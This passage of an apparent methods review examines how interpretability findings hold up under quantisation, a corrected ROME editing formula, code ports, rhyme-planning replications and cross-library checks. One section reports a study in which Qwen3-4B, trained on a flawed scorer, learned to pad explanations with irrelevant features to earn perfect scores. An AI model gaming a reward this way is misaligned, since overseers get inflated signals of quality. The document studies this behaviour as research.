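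The location of the damage may also depend on the method. Zhou and colleagues and Hu and Ramachandran both found that Llama's early layers are sensitive, but they disagreed about two other models. In Mistral, Zhou and colleagues found early damage, while Hu and Ramachandran found that restoring the last layer helped most. In Qwen3-8B, Zhou and colleagues found evenly spread damage, while Hu and Ramachandran found that three early layers accounted for essentially all the loss. One study used GPTQ and factual questions, and the other used round-to-nearest quantisation and 22 varied tasks. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

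### Restoring circuit heads and random heads

Sathyanarayanan and Xu studied individual heads. In most of their tests, they quantised the activations to 4 bits and left the weights at full precision, so the results are only indirect evidence about 4-bit weights files. In their retrieval task, the model reads 16 random key–value pairs and must recall the value for one key.

They first used a gradient-based approximation to activation patching on 500 examples to estimate which heads contributed most to the log-probability lost through quantisation. On 500 new examples, they replaced the outputs of the top 30 heads with their full-precision values. This recovered 71% of the lost log-probability in Qwen3-4B, 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and 59% in Qwen3-1.7B, which have between 448 and 1,152 heads each.

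They then kept the activations of these 30 "circuit heads" at 8 bits, and compared the result with doing the same for 30 random heads. The table gives accuracy on the retrieval task:

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit activations | Circuit heads at 8 bits | Random heads at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.5% | 41.9% | 44.3% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.2% | 28.3% | 32.3% | 28.5% |
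| Qwen3-4B | 51.0% | 42.6% | 44.4% | 42.4% |

Random heads gave the Qwen models no benefit and Llama a little, so the benefit depends on choosing the right heads. But the benefit is small, and it was less reliable with a better-tuned version of the quantiser, where Llama gained 0.3 points from the circuit heads and 0.5 from the random ones. When the researchers also quantised Llama's weights to 4 bits, the model again gained more from the circuit heads (3.6 points) than from the random ones (1.7). None of these changes clearly improved the models' answers to ordinary factual questions.

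The results suggest that a few dozen heads still account for much of the retrieval in the quantised model. They don't show that the ranking of heads stayed the same, because the researchers chose heads by how much restoring them would improve performance, rather than by how much removing them reduces it at each precision.

Comparing precisions one head at a time could miss a change that is spread across a group of heads. In the experiment, at most two of the top 12 retrieval heads in each model helped when restored alone, but restoring the top 30 together recovered most of the loss.

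### What a researcher with only 4-bit weights can claim

A 4-bit study can fully support a causal claim about the 4-bit model. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) ran three audio language models in NF4 and changed the attention of 100 heads in each. This made the models describe a chosen speaker on 90.7% to 99.0% of trials. That result holds for the quantised models even if a different 100 heads would rank highest at full precision. Das says the 4-bit weights are a real threat to the accuracy of the head ranking.

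The same study supports only a prediction about the original model. The prediction is fairly strong if the effect is large, the quantised model performs almost as well as the original, and the claim concerns a broad region of the network. It is weak for a head near the cut-off of a top-ten list or a feature that barely activates, and it has little value if the model was quantised to 2 bits.

Checking the prediction at full precision takes much less compute than repeating the study. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one on 200 prompts takes 204,800 runs. The check needs only the intact model, the model with the chosen heads removed, and perhaps 20 matched controls with random sets of heads removed. That is 22 × 200 = 4,400 runs, or about 2% of the original number. Scoring fixed answers avoids generating text, so even a slow run on an ordinary processor may be practical. The smallest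 useful check omits the random sets and takes 400 runs.

If 16-bit weights can't be used, 8-bit weights are a reasonable second choice. Hu and Ramachandran found that the 8-bit scores of all eight models they tested were within 0.005 of the 16-bit scores, and at least 98% of Duan's features survived at 8 bits. But Singh and Sajjad found that Phi-2 lost 17 points at 8 bits on a test of classifying film reviews.

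If the effect disappears at full precision, the rounded weights may be responsible, but so may the program, because quantised models often run through different code. To separate the two, the researcher can convert the 4-bit weights back to 16-bit numbers without undoing the rounding, as Duan did, and run them through the ordinary model code:

| 4-bit file in its own code | Rounded weights in ordinary code | Original weights in ordinary code | Likely explanation |
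|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | Effect | The finding holds for both models |
| Effect | Effect | No effect | The finding is true only of the compressed model |
| Effect | No effect | No effect | The 4-bit code or its arithmetic produced the effect |

The short check tests only the heads that the 4-bit study selected. It can't find a head that matters at full precision but looked unimportant at 4 bits, like the fourth input in the example with four weights. Finding those heads requires a new search on the original model.

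## What changed when published findings were rebuilt in new code?

Few researchers have rebuilt a published finding about a network component in new code and reported the comparison in detail. Three cases come close, and their results differed. A serious side effect of a fact-editing method disappeared when another team corrected a formula in the code. An effect of flawed training rewards kept its direction but shrank to less than half its size when the team that discovered it reran the experiment with a different software library and machine. An experiment on rhyme planning gave a similar curve on different models, but without the internal features that were supposed to explain it.

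### How ROME edits a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one fact in a language model by altering one matrix in one MLP layer. Meng and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), partly to test their claim that GPT models store facts in MLP layers. If the claim was true, an edit in the right place should change the model's answer to differently worded questions about that fact and leave other facts alone. Edits worked best in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and they took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

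ROME treats the second matrix of the MLP layer, W, as a lookup table. The numbers that enter the matrix at the subject's last token are the key, k, and the vector that comes out, Wk, is the value. To make a model name Joe Biden as president of the United States, ROME first searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Joe Biden". It then adds a correction Δ to W, so that the key for "the United States" produces v*:

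Δ = (v* − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C summarises the keys of many other texts, and its inverse shifts the correction away from the directions most common in those keys. Multiplying Δ by k cancels the fraction and leaves v* − Wk, the required change in the output.

The key depends on the words before the subject, so ROME calculates it several times with random text in front and averages the results. The two candidates for k are this averaged key, k̄, and the key from the bare prompt, k°. The published formula uses the averaged key throughout.

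### Single edits that broke the whole model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME to write false statements from the CounterFact dataset into three models, restoring the original model before each edit. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity on ordinary sentences rose above 1,000, from between 37 and 69 before editing. A single edit collapsed GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama-2-7B in 21. In the worst case, GPT-J's accuracy on a two-choice test of common sense fell from 75% to 52%, where guessing would give 50%.

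The usual check for side effects could miss the damage. One edit to GPT-2 XL was meant to change the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. The edit got a perfect score for leaving unrelated facts unchanged, but the edited model's perplexity was 6,275.

Several teams had independently reported these collapses, but they were presumably all running ROME code with the same origin. If so, their agreement could not show whether the collapses came from the networks or from the code. The networks were a plausible cause, since a few facts might be so entangled with everything else that nobody can change them safely.

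Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, noticed that the harmful edits had unusually large corrections. They found nothing in ROME's mathematics to explain this, so they turned to the code. The key appears four times in the formula, and in two of those places the original program used the plain key:

Δ as coded = (v* − Wk°) · (C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk°)

Multiplying this version by the plain key still gives exactly the change that the bare prompt needs, so the edit appears to succeed. But the denominator can come close to zero when its two keys differ, which makes the correction enormous. When the keys are the same, the denominator behaves like a squared length and is always positive.

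An invented example with two-number keys shows the effect. Ignore C, let the averaged key be (2, 0), and suppose the output has to rise by 1:

| Keys in the formula | Plain key | Denominator | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged key throughout | Not used | 4 | (0.5, 0) |
| Mixed, ordinary subject | (1.8, 0.4) | 3.6 | (0.56, 0) |
| Mixed, unusual subject | (0.02, 3) | 0.04 | (50, 0) |

In the last row, the bare prompt gets the required value of 1, because 50 × 0.02 = 1. But the output for any other text whose key starts with a 1 now shifts by 50.

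Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found the same mismatch independently and measured the denominators. In GPT-2 XL they averaged 0.04 for the harmful edits and 9.60 for ordinary ones. The team then put the averaged key in all four places and repeated the harmful edits. The table gives the highest perplexity that any of these edits produced:

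| Model | Unedited | Original code | Averaged key throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

They also explained why so few facts caused a collapse. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a one-word subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, and in these two models its internal values differ greatly from those of later tokens. Putting random text before the subject moves it out of first position, so its averaged key looks normal while its plain key does not. Llama-2-7B normally avoids this problem because its tokeniser adds a start marker, but it collapsed on such subjects when the team removed the marker. Its original 21 harmful edits involve subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and nobody has explained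 why these cause a collapse.

The collapse involved a real oddity in the networks, but the oddity did damage only because of a mistake in the program.

### What the corrected code changed

Gupta and colleagues tested two repairs on GPT-J, one with the averaged key in all four places and one with the plain key. Their score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the new fact becomes more probable than the old one, how often this also happens with paraphrased prompts, and how often unrelated facts stay intact.

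| 5,000 edits to GPT-J | Original code | Averaged key | Plain key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each made to a fresh copy of the model | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.4 |
| Made one after another to the same copy | 57.5 | 80.2 | 75.6 |

The fault barely affects average scores when each edit is made separately. GPT-2 XL scored slightly higher with the original code (89.35) than with the repaired code (89.18). Only 85 of CounterFact's 21,919 entries broke GPT-J, about one in 260, which is too few to change an average much. In a long sequence of edits, however, a single harmful edit ruins the model for every edit after it.

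The repaired code often failed to write the formerly harmful facts, a problem that the perplexity figures don't measure. Yang and colleagues found that it succeeded on these facts only 5% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 31% in GPT-J, while the rate for ordinary facts is typically above 90%. This follows from the algebra, because the repaired formula guarantees the right output for the averaged key, and for these subjects the plain key is far from the averaged one. When the team put random text in front of the test prompts as well, success rose to 100% in both models, though success on paraphrased prompts stayed at 17% and 33%.

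Only the intervention code was new in this second implementation, and it established that the sudden collapse came from the original code. It doesn't test the larger claim that facts are stored in the middle MLP layers, because both teams corrected how ROME makes an edit but neither used the corrected code to repeat the comparison between layers. Zhang and Nanda's comparison of ways to corrupt a prompt bears more directly on that claim.

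### Later work on editing

Later studies use code in which the key mismatch has been repaired. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used this code and found another problem, in the measurement code. On questions that Llama-2-7B-chat had previously got wrong, repaired ROME scored 95.5% by the field's usual test but only 58.5% when the model had to answer in the normal way. The usual test feeds the model the correct answer token by token and stops at the length of that answer, which hides the errors an edited model makes when it gives the right name and then keeps going. Across six editing methods, average success fell from about 96% to 38.5%.

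The repair also did not make long sequences of edits safe. In the same study, repaired ROME had a success rate of 0.1% after 1,000 consecutive edits in all three models tested. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, applied real updates from Wikidata to Llama-2-7B, and both the original and the repaired ROME collapsed within a few hundred edits. These results are not directly comparable with the 5,000 edits that GPT-J withstood, because the model, the facts and the measure were all different. The GPT-J score counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, which is much easier to achieve than getting the model to produce the new answer. Gupta and colleagues had also warned that gradual damage remained after the repair.

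Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, attributed the gradual damage to overfitting and steady growth in the size of the edited matrix. By limiting both, they made up to 10,000 edits in a row without hurting the model's performance on other tasks. Later papers still describe the problem. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit, a method built for long sequences, lasts longer than competing methods but still ends in collapse. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the repaired ROME's update as more stable, but existing methods as either limited to simple memorisation or prone to degrade as edits accumulate.

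### A training experiment moved from a laptop to a GPU

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) is useful here because it documents a port to new code in unusual detail, including the parts that went badly. The study intervened on training rewards rather than network components, so it provides no evidence about what any head or neuron does.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. The policy is a program with 124,416 possible inputs, so they could calculate exactly which features of a request mattered and use that to score every explanation. They then trained copies of the model on deliberately flawed scores and used the exact score to measure the explanations' actual quality. One flawed scorer checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the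 decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones, so the model learned to add irrelevant features to its answers. In one example from late in training, it cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and received a perfect score from the flawed scorer.

The damage is how much lower a model's exact score is when it is trained on the flawed reward instead of the exact one. The team first ran the experiment on a laptop with MLX, Apple's machine-learning library, and 4-bit weights. Averaged over two random seeds, the exact score was 0.871 after training on the exact reward and 0.653 after training on the flawed one, so the damage was 0.218.

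They then translated their training program line by line into PyTorch and ran it on an NVIDIA T4 GPU. They kept the learning rate, sampling temperature, number of attempts per question and other settings, but added checks for faults that raise no error, because two had already occurred. An existing MLX training library had produced "trained" files that were byte-for-byte identical to the untrained ones. Another run had loaded an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model, onto the wrong model because of a name clash. The PyTorch program confirms that the first step changes a weight, stops if the model gives the same answer at every attempt, and checks that each adapter belongs to the model it is loading.

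The rebuild therefore used a new library, new arithmetic and a new processor, but the same people wrote it. They were translating their own program, so they would probably have carried over any mistake in the training logic.

### Five attempts to explain the missing damage

The damage was positive in all 10 PyTorch runs in the main comparison and more than two standard errors above zero in seven. But it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, so even the largest value was less than half the original. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote down possible explanations in advance and tested five:

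| Suspected cause | Change made in PyTorch | Damage after the change | Damage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller adapter than in MLX | 7.3 million trainable weights instead of 1.3 million | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| Quantised weights in MLX | 4-bit weights (NF4) instead of 16-bit | 0.034 | 0.083 |
| Precision of the adapter | 32-bit instead of 16-bit | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| Weaker starting model | Longer preliminary training for Qwen | 0.061 and 0.096 (two seeds) | 0.084 |
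| Too little training on the reward | 300 steps instead of 150, for the smaller model Phi-3.5-mini | −0.011 | 0.017 |

The standard errors are between 0.024 and 0.039, and no value in the table is close to 0.218. "Positive in all 10" is true, but it makes the result look slightly better than it is because the 10 don't include the 300-step run. The team also wanted to try a model with 8 billion parameters, but it didn't fit in the T4's memory.

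Each test changed only one thing at a time, so the tests don't rule out an effect from combining changes. MLX had combined 4-bit weights with a 32-bit adapter, and none of the PyTorch runs did. Quantisation could also still be the cause, because NF4 and MLX's own 4-bit format round the weights differently.

Damage here is the difference between the result of training on the exact reward, which is the control, and the result of training on the flawed one. With the same adapter size as in MLX, the two PyTorch seeds averaged about 0.805 after training on the exact reward and 0.717 after training on the flawed one, compared with 0.871 and 0.653 in MLX. About half of the missing damage therefore comes from the control, which ended lower in PyTorch for reasons unrelated to the flawed scorer. The rest comes from the flawed-reward runs, which ended higher, so an explanation of the smaller damage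 needs to account for both changes.

The original figure is also less certain than its standard error of 0.018 suggests, because that error reflects the choice of 96 test questions but not variation between training runs. The two MLX controls differed only in their random seed but ended at 0.838 and 0.905. Running more seeds on the laptop might well bring 0.218 down, though probably not by more than half.

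One of the team's predictions did come true. Phi-3.5-mini's damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087 when it had longer preliminary training. They take this to mean that a model must reach a threshold of competence before it can exploit the flaw. The rise of 0.070 has a standard error of about 0.05, so it could easily be chance.

The behaviour behind the damage did reappear in PyTorch. In every run, the model trained on the flawed reward cited more features than its control, by an average of 0.8 to 2.2 (4.3 in MLX), and the flawed scorer overrated its answers. From the MLX runs, the team had fitted an equation that predicts damage from how often a scorer prefers the worse of two explanations and how often training updates the model. The equation predicted damage of 0.311 for the first PyTorch run with this scorer, but the measured damage was 0.084. The team still stands by the direction of the effect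 and the broad ordering of the scorers, but does not claim that any coefficients hold outside MLX.

### Rhyme planning in Claude and in small open models

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The team studied this with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder. It reconstructs the outputs of MLP layers from learned features, each of which can write to several layers. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The team suppressed those features and added one for "green" at one token position at a time, and the last word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding a planned-word feature made the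 line end in that word 70% of the time.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) rebuilt the experiment on a single consumer graphics card. Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary, so Jacopin used four open models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters) and six open transcoders, in seven main combinations.

The method for finding features also had to change. Anthropic's team had worked backwards from a finished rhyme to the features that contributed to it. Jacopin had no tool to do this for the open transcoders, and instead searched for features whose output vectors point towards rhyming words. These features push the model to say a word immediately, so they may not be the ones that represent an intention to say it six words later.

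Jacopin separates three claims in the original result: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the line break, and features for the planned word are active there. Only the last two are evidence of planning, because a model that picks its rhyme at the last moment would also respond to the intervention at a single position, just before the rhyme.

The first claim held in all seven combinations. The probability of the injected word stayed flat wherever Jacopin intervened, except for one spike. At the spike, the probability rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and reached 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. In the five Qwen combinations it stayed below 0.01, too low to affect what the model writes.

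But the spike was in a different place. Jacopin's prompts ended just before the rhyme word, and the spike fell on the last token of the prompt in six combinations and one token earlier in the seventh. Intervening at a line break had no effect. Features chosen at random also made their own words more likely at the last token in 25 of 30 draws, though never to a probability above 0.003. Interventions at that position affect the output most, so we can infer little about rhyme from the spike's location. Its height is more informative, at least in Gemma and Llama.

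### Looking for a plan at the line break

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also stopped prompts at the line break, intervened there, and let the models write the whole last line, collecting 8,640 lines. In Gemma, the injected word "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, as in "Around the town, she went about." But the rhyme at the end generally stayed the same.

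The result depends on whether lines ending in "around" itself are counted. The measure Jacopin had fixed in advance included them, and by that measure lines ending in the injected rhyme group rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, which looks like weak evidence for planning. Without them, the counts were 17 and 23, a difference well within chance. In a stricter count, Jacopin dropped every line containing "around", and the number fell from 17 to 0. He reads this as a sign that the intervention removes rhymes the model would otherwise have produced, but that goes too far, because only 17 of the 720 steered lines lack the word, and at the normal rate fewer than one of them would have had the rhyme anyway.

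His last experiment is the most informative because it doesn't use transcoders. He wrote pairs of poems whose first three lines differed only in the last word of the third, which sets the rhyme for the fourth. He then copied all of the model's internal values at the line break from one poem into the other. If the plan were there, the fourth line should have taken the rhyme of the poem that supplied the values. This happened in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch (p = 0.12), and the test could have detected a rate of 1.4%. As a no-op control, he patched poems with their own values, and nothing changed.

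Only Gemma rhymed reliably enough on these poems for the test. The test could also miss a plan encoded at the line break, because the patch leaves the last word of the third line in place and later tokens can attend to it directly. If that word conflicted with the plan, the model might still rhyme with the word.

The rebuild also revealed a misplaced hook in Jacopin's earlier code, which had reported three rhyme features as active at the last token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. That code gave the transcoder the residual stream after the MLP layer, but the transcoder was trained on the values before it. With the correct input, all three features were exactly 0. Jacopin determined which input was correct by checking how well the transcoder reconstructed the MLP's output from each. The correct input gave a cosine similarity of 0.945 in one late layer, and the wrong one gave a worse reconstruction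 than predicting all zeros.

The features that Jacopin "suppresses" were already off at the position where the intervention works. Subtracting them removes nothing and just pushes the model away from certain words. Anthropic's team had suppressed features that were active, so the two experiments test different things even though both interventions are called suppression.

### What a failure on other models can show

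Jacopin's study is an extension because it used different trained models. It also changed the transcoder, the feature search and some of the prompts. It therefore can't show that Anthropic's team was wrong about Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Jacopin doesn't claim that it does. He estimates that Claude is a hundred to a thousand times the size of his models, and cites work by Hanna and Ameisen in which rhyme planning in the Qwen3 family gets stronger with scale. The results may differ because small models improvise while large ones plan. They may also differ because the open transcoders miss features that Anthropic's much larger one captured. The patching test makes missing features a less likely explanation for Gemma, but it doesn't address whether planning depends on model size.

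By the same reasoning, getting the same curve again doesn't confirm the original finding. Jacopin had described an earlier set of these sweeps as a replication of Anthropic's figure. He now says that they reproduce its shape but not its mechanism. That seems right, because one would expect a single spike next to the rhyme even from a model with no plan.

The study supports a narrower conclusion, that in these small models, intervening at the line break on the features Jacopin found can't redirect the rhyme. It also shows that a curve with one spike is poor evidence of planning unless the spike comes well before the rhyming word. Anthropic's spike did, so this criticism doesn't apply to the original result. Testing that result properly would require running new intervention code on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which nobody outside Anthropic can do.

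### Sign, size and mechanism

A rebuilt experiment can match the original in sign (the effect goes in the same direction), size (the effect is about as large), and mechanism (the same internal process produces the effect).

| | ROME collapse | Flawed training reward | Rhyme planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Intervention code | Program, library, arithmetic and processor | All of these, plus the model, transcoder and features |
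| Sign | Effect gone | Same direction | One spike, but at another position |
| Size | Perplexity of 71 instead of 26,085 (GPT-2 XL) | 0.017 to 0.096 instead of 0.218 | Not comparable |
| Mechanism | Mismatched keys in the program | Padding, as before | Planned-word features not found |

The claim determines whether a replication must reproduce an effect's sign, its size, or evidence of its mechanism. For "Removing this head hurts arithmetic," reproducing the sign is enough. A ranking of heads also requires comparing sizes, because two implementations can show that every head on a list helps and still rank the heads differently. "This head copies the name into the answer" is a claim about mechanism, which matching effect sizes alone can't establish.

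The sign is also the easiest to match by luck. If a reward had no effect and each run were independent, the damage would still come out positive half the time, so a single matching sign is very weak evidence. Ten positives in a row would have a chance of 1 in 1,024, which is good evidence of an effect even allowing for the code and test questions that the PyTorch runs mostly share.

Jacopin's figures of 0.48 and 0.85 can't be compared in size with the original result, because Anthropic's team published neither the strength of its intervention nor the baseline probability. His own results depended heavily on details of the setup. In one Qwen combination, swapping the injected feature for another changed the rise in probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Even with identical weights, changes in the software that runs the model moved one of his headline probabilities from 0.777 to 0.687.

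The mechanism test can give a different result from the other two, and it isn't always the one that fails. The padding survived the move to PyTorch although the size of the damage changed, while the rhyme curve kept its shape with no sign of the planned-word features. To replicate a mechanism, researchers therefore have to measure it separately, as Jacopin did by patching the line break and the ROME teams did by examining the denominators. The ROME teams could also name the cause with confidence because their program differed from the original in only two terms of one formula.

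## If a second implementation agrees, how much does that prove?

Agreement rules out faults in the parts that differ between two implementations. A fault in a shared part produces the same wrong result twice, so a match proves more when the implementations share less. In one recent study, two runs matched perfectly but shared nearly everything.

### One transfer experiment in two libraries

*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) tests whether changing an operation, such as from "next" to "previous", carries over from numbers to letters inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model. The experiment matched the integers 0 to 15 with the letters a to p. It also used sixteen four-digit binary strings. The operations were successor, predecessor and reflection (15 minus the number), and counting wrapped around at the ends.

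Shan's own example starts from the number 3:

1. Ask the model for the successor of 3, and record the vector that one layer produces at the point where the answer begins. Do the same for the predecessor of 3.
2. Subtract the successor vector from the predecessor vector. The difference should carry the change from "next" to "previous".
3. Add 5 to the starting number, which gives 8, the letter i. Because of this shift, the edit can't succeed just by carrying over the answer for the letter that matches 3.
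4. Ask for the successor of i, add the difference to the vector at the same layer, and see whether the answer moves from j to h.

This is a form of steering, with a separate direction for each of the 16 starting states. Shan defined the margin as the log-probability of h minus that of j, and measured how far the edit moved it:

recovery = (margin after the edit − margin before) / (margin when asked for the predecessor − margin before)

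A recovery of 1 means that the edit had the same effect on the margin as asking for the predecessor.

There were 36 candidates, from two prompt wordings, three pairs of symbol sets and six ordered changes of operation. In a first round, Shan chose layers 20 and 21 of the model's 28 (counting from zero) and fixed them for all candidates. Five candidates passed that round and three passed a second round on inputs kept aside. Only one passed both: successor to predecessor, between integers and letters, with the fully spelled-out wording. The controls for this candidate came out as follows in the second round:

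| What Shan added to the vector | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| The correct difference | 0.554 |
| A difference from the wrong pair of operations, equally long | 0.287 |
| Random vectors of the same length (32 per edit) | 0.034 |
| Nothing, or the vector's own value (four no-op controls) | 0 |

The full effect clearly depends on more than the size of the push. But the wrong operation produces about half of it, so Shan doesn't attribute all of the recovery to using the right one.

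These results came from PyVene, a library for intervening on neural networks. Shan then repeated both rounds for the surviving candidate in NNsight. The second round produced 12 effect estimates: four measures, each calculated for integers to letters, letters to integers, and both together. All 12 matched, as did their confidence intervals and p-values.

### What the match rules out

Sorted by the five layers of an implementation, the two runs compare like this:

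| Layer | The same in both runs | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights file | The same revision of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Nothing |
| Model code | Transformers 4.57.6 | Nothing |
| Arithmetic and hardware | PyTorch 2.11.0, an NVIDIA RTX 3090 | Nothing |
| Intervention code | Layers, token position, recipe for the vectors | The library |
| Measurement code | Prompts, scoring rule, statistical tests | Nothing |

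Shan also designed both runs, with AI assistants helping to write the code, which is not public.

The match is good evidence against a fault in either library. If one library had edited the wrong layer, or only the first prompt in a batch, the numbers should have differed. The check was worthwhile because such faults do occur, as the change to transformers 4.54 showed.

The match can't reveal an error in the shared code for Qwen, in the scoring of answers or in the statistics. It also doesn't test the other 35 candidates. For example, it would not have revealed a PyVene fault that affected only the binary strings.

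The number of matching estimates adds little evidence, because all 12 come from applying the same statistical procedure to the same set of edits. Once the underlying values matched, the estimates had to match too. Two correct libraries should give practically identical values here, because Shan used deterministic settings on the same model of GPU. The confidence intervals come from 10,000 random resamples of the data, so their exact match suggests that the sequence of random draws was also the same.

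A rough calculation shows how much sharing matters. Suppose that a fault produced one in five published results of some kind. Suppose also that two correct programs always agree, and that a fault in only one of them always breaks the agreement. If s is the proportion of false results whose fault would also be in the second program, the chance that a result is false after a match is

0.2s / (0.2s + 0.8)

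| Proportion of faults shared (s) | Chance that the result is false, before | After a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 2% |

These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured s for interpretability. The value might be low, because several of the faults described in earlier sections were in the intervention code, the one layer that Shan partly replaced. But the worst of those faults were not library bugs, so the same author could repeat them in a new library. Someone who believes that a head's output can be cut after the output matrix, as in the program that Huang audited, will put the hook there in any library.

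### Programs that fail together

Models released by different companies can share a fault in their code. Kim and colleagues count the identical faulty lines for Zamba2 and Nemotron-H as one defect. If those lines caused a false result in a patching study of Zamba2, repeating the study on Nemotron-H could produce the same false result, which would look like confirmation from a second company's larger model. The reports of models collapsing after ROME edits probably had the same weakness.

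Comparing the two source files will reveal copied lines, but not a misunderstanding that both programmers shared. Engineers have long worried about shared mistakes in systems that run several separately written programs and take a majority vote, which works only if the programs seldom fail on the same input. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers worked separately from the same specification, and their programs failed together more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and an ambiguous specification can mislead every reader in the same way.

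Overlap between two programs' failures can greatly increase how often both are wrong. If each program is wrong on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both will be wrong on 0.01% of inputs. If half of each program's failures come from a shared misunderstanding, both will be wrong on at least 0.5%, or at least fifty times as often.

A close numerical match is much stronger evidence against unrelated bugs than a matching sign, because two unrelated bugs will rarely produce the same wrong effect size to three decimal places. But it is no evidence against a shared bug, which can produce exactly the same wrong number in both implementations.

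### Eighty-five attempts at one result

Social scientists have measured what happens when many people rebuild the same analysis, though no comparable experiment exists for neural network components. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) recruited 85 teams to reproduce a 2014 study of immigration and public support for welfare policies, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group received the article and its code, and wrote new code based on the original. The other received an anonymised description of the methods, along with the direction and significance of the results, but no code or numerical results. Both groups had the same survey data.

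| | With the original code | With a description only |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 39 | 46 |
| Results with the same sign and significance | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Results within 1% of the original | 76.9% | 48.1% |
| Teams with at least 95% of results matching in sign and significance | 79.5% | 62.5% |
| Teams with at least 95% of results within 1% | 61.5% | 6.5% |

The headline figures of 95.7% and 89.3% are proportions of individual results, not of teams. Only 14 teams came within 1% on every result, and all of them had the original code.

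Some of the errors were slips, such as pasting a block of code without changing the variable name, or swapping the 1996 and 2006 surveys. Breznau and colleagues found 29 clear mistakes of this kind in 24 teams. More often, a team made a reasonable choice that differed from the original. For example, some teams counted people who helped in a family business as outside the labour force, while the original study counted them as part-time workers, a detail given in its code but not in its article. The equivalent in an ablation study would be a paper that contains the sentence "we removed head H" but gives the replacement value or the hook's position only in the code.

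The gap between the groups doesn't measure the effect of the code alone, because the group without the code also had a less complete description of the study. Teams were also scored on whether they matched the original result, which isn't the same as being correct. If the original code had contained a mistake, the group that saw the code would have been more likely to copy the mistake and would still have scored well. The code group's higher score therefore shows that seeing the code makes a match easier to get, but not that these teams would have been better at finding an error.

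Breznau and colleagues estimate that a reliable verdict takes at least three replicators. Across both groups, 92.5% of results matched in sign and significance. If that is the chance that one replicator is right, the chance that at least two out of three are right is

0.925³ + 3 × 0.925² × 0.075 = 0.984

which passes their target of 95%, while a single replicator does not. But this calculation treats the errors as independent. If all three replicators read the same ambiguous sentence in the same wrong way, the majority will be wrong however many of them there are.

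### A scale of independence

Re-running the original code costs the least. In an evaluation of 30 interpretability projects, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, report that human experts needed 2.2 hours per project on average to run the code, check the claims and try the finding on new cases. At the other end, Breznau and colleagues gave their teams three weeks and granted extensions. The possible repeats can be arranged by how much they still share with the original:

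| Kind of repeat | Still shared | What it can newly expose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-run | Everything, except perhaps the machine | Missing files, results that change from run to run | Hours |
| The author replaces one layer | The author and all the other layers | Faults in that layer | Low, since most of the code stays |
| The author ports the whole program | The author's understanding of the method | Faults in libraries and arithmetic | A full port, which may differ in ways that are hard to explain |
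| Other people write new code with the original in view | Any mistake they copy from it | Slips that a fresh reader notices | A rewrite, with some new errors |
| Other people rebuild from the text | The text and its ambiguities | Code that doesn't do what the text describes | A rewrite, with many more new errors |
| Other people rebuild from the text without knowing the result | The text and its ambiguities | Also results that people reach by adjusting the code until it matches | The same, with no target to debug against |

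Shan's NNsight run belongs in the second row and the move from MLX to PyTorch in the third. The teams that had only a description fall between the last two rows, since they knew the direction of each result but not its size. *Replicability of simulation studies for the investigation of statistical methods* describes a project whose teams took the details of published simulation studies from the articles and wrote new code in a language of their choice. In each team, one person wrote and ran the code, and at least one other reviewed it and gave feedback. Such a review takes little effort and can catch some of the errors introduced in a rebuild.

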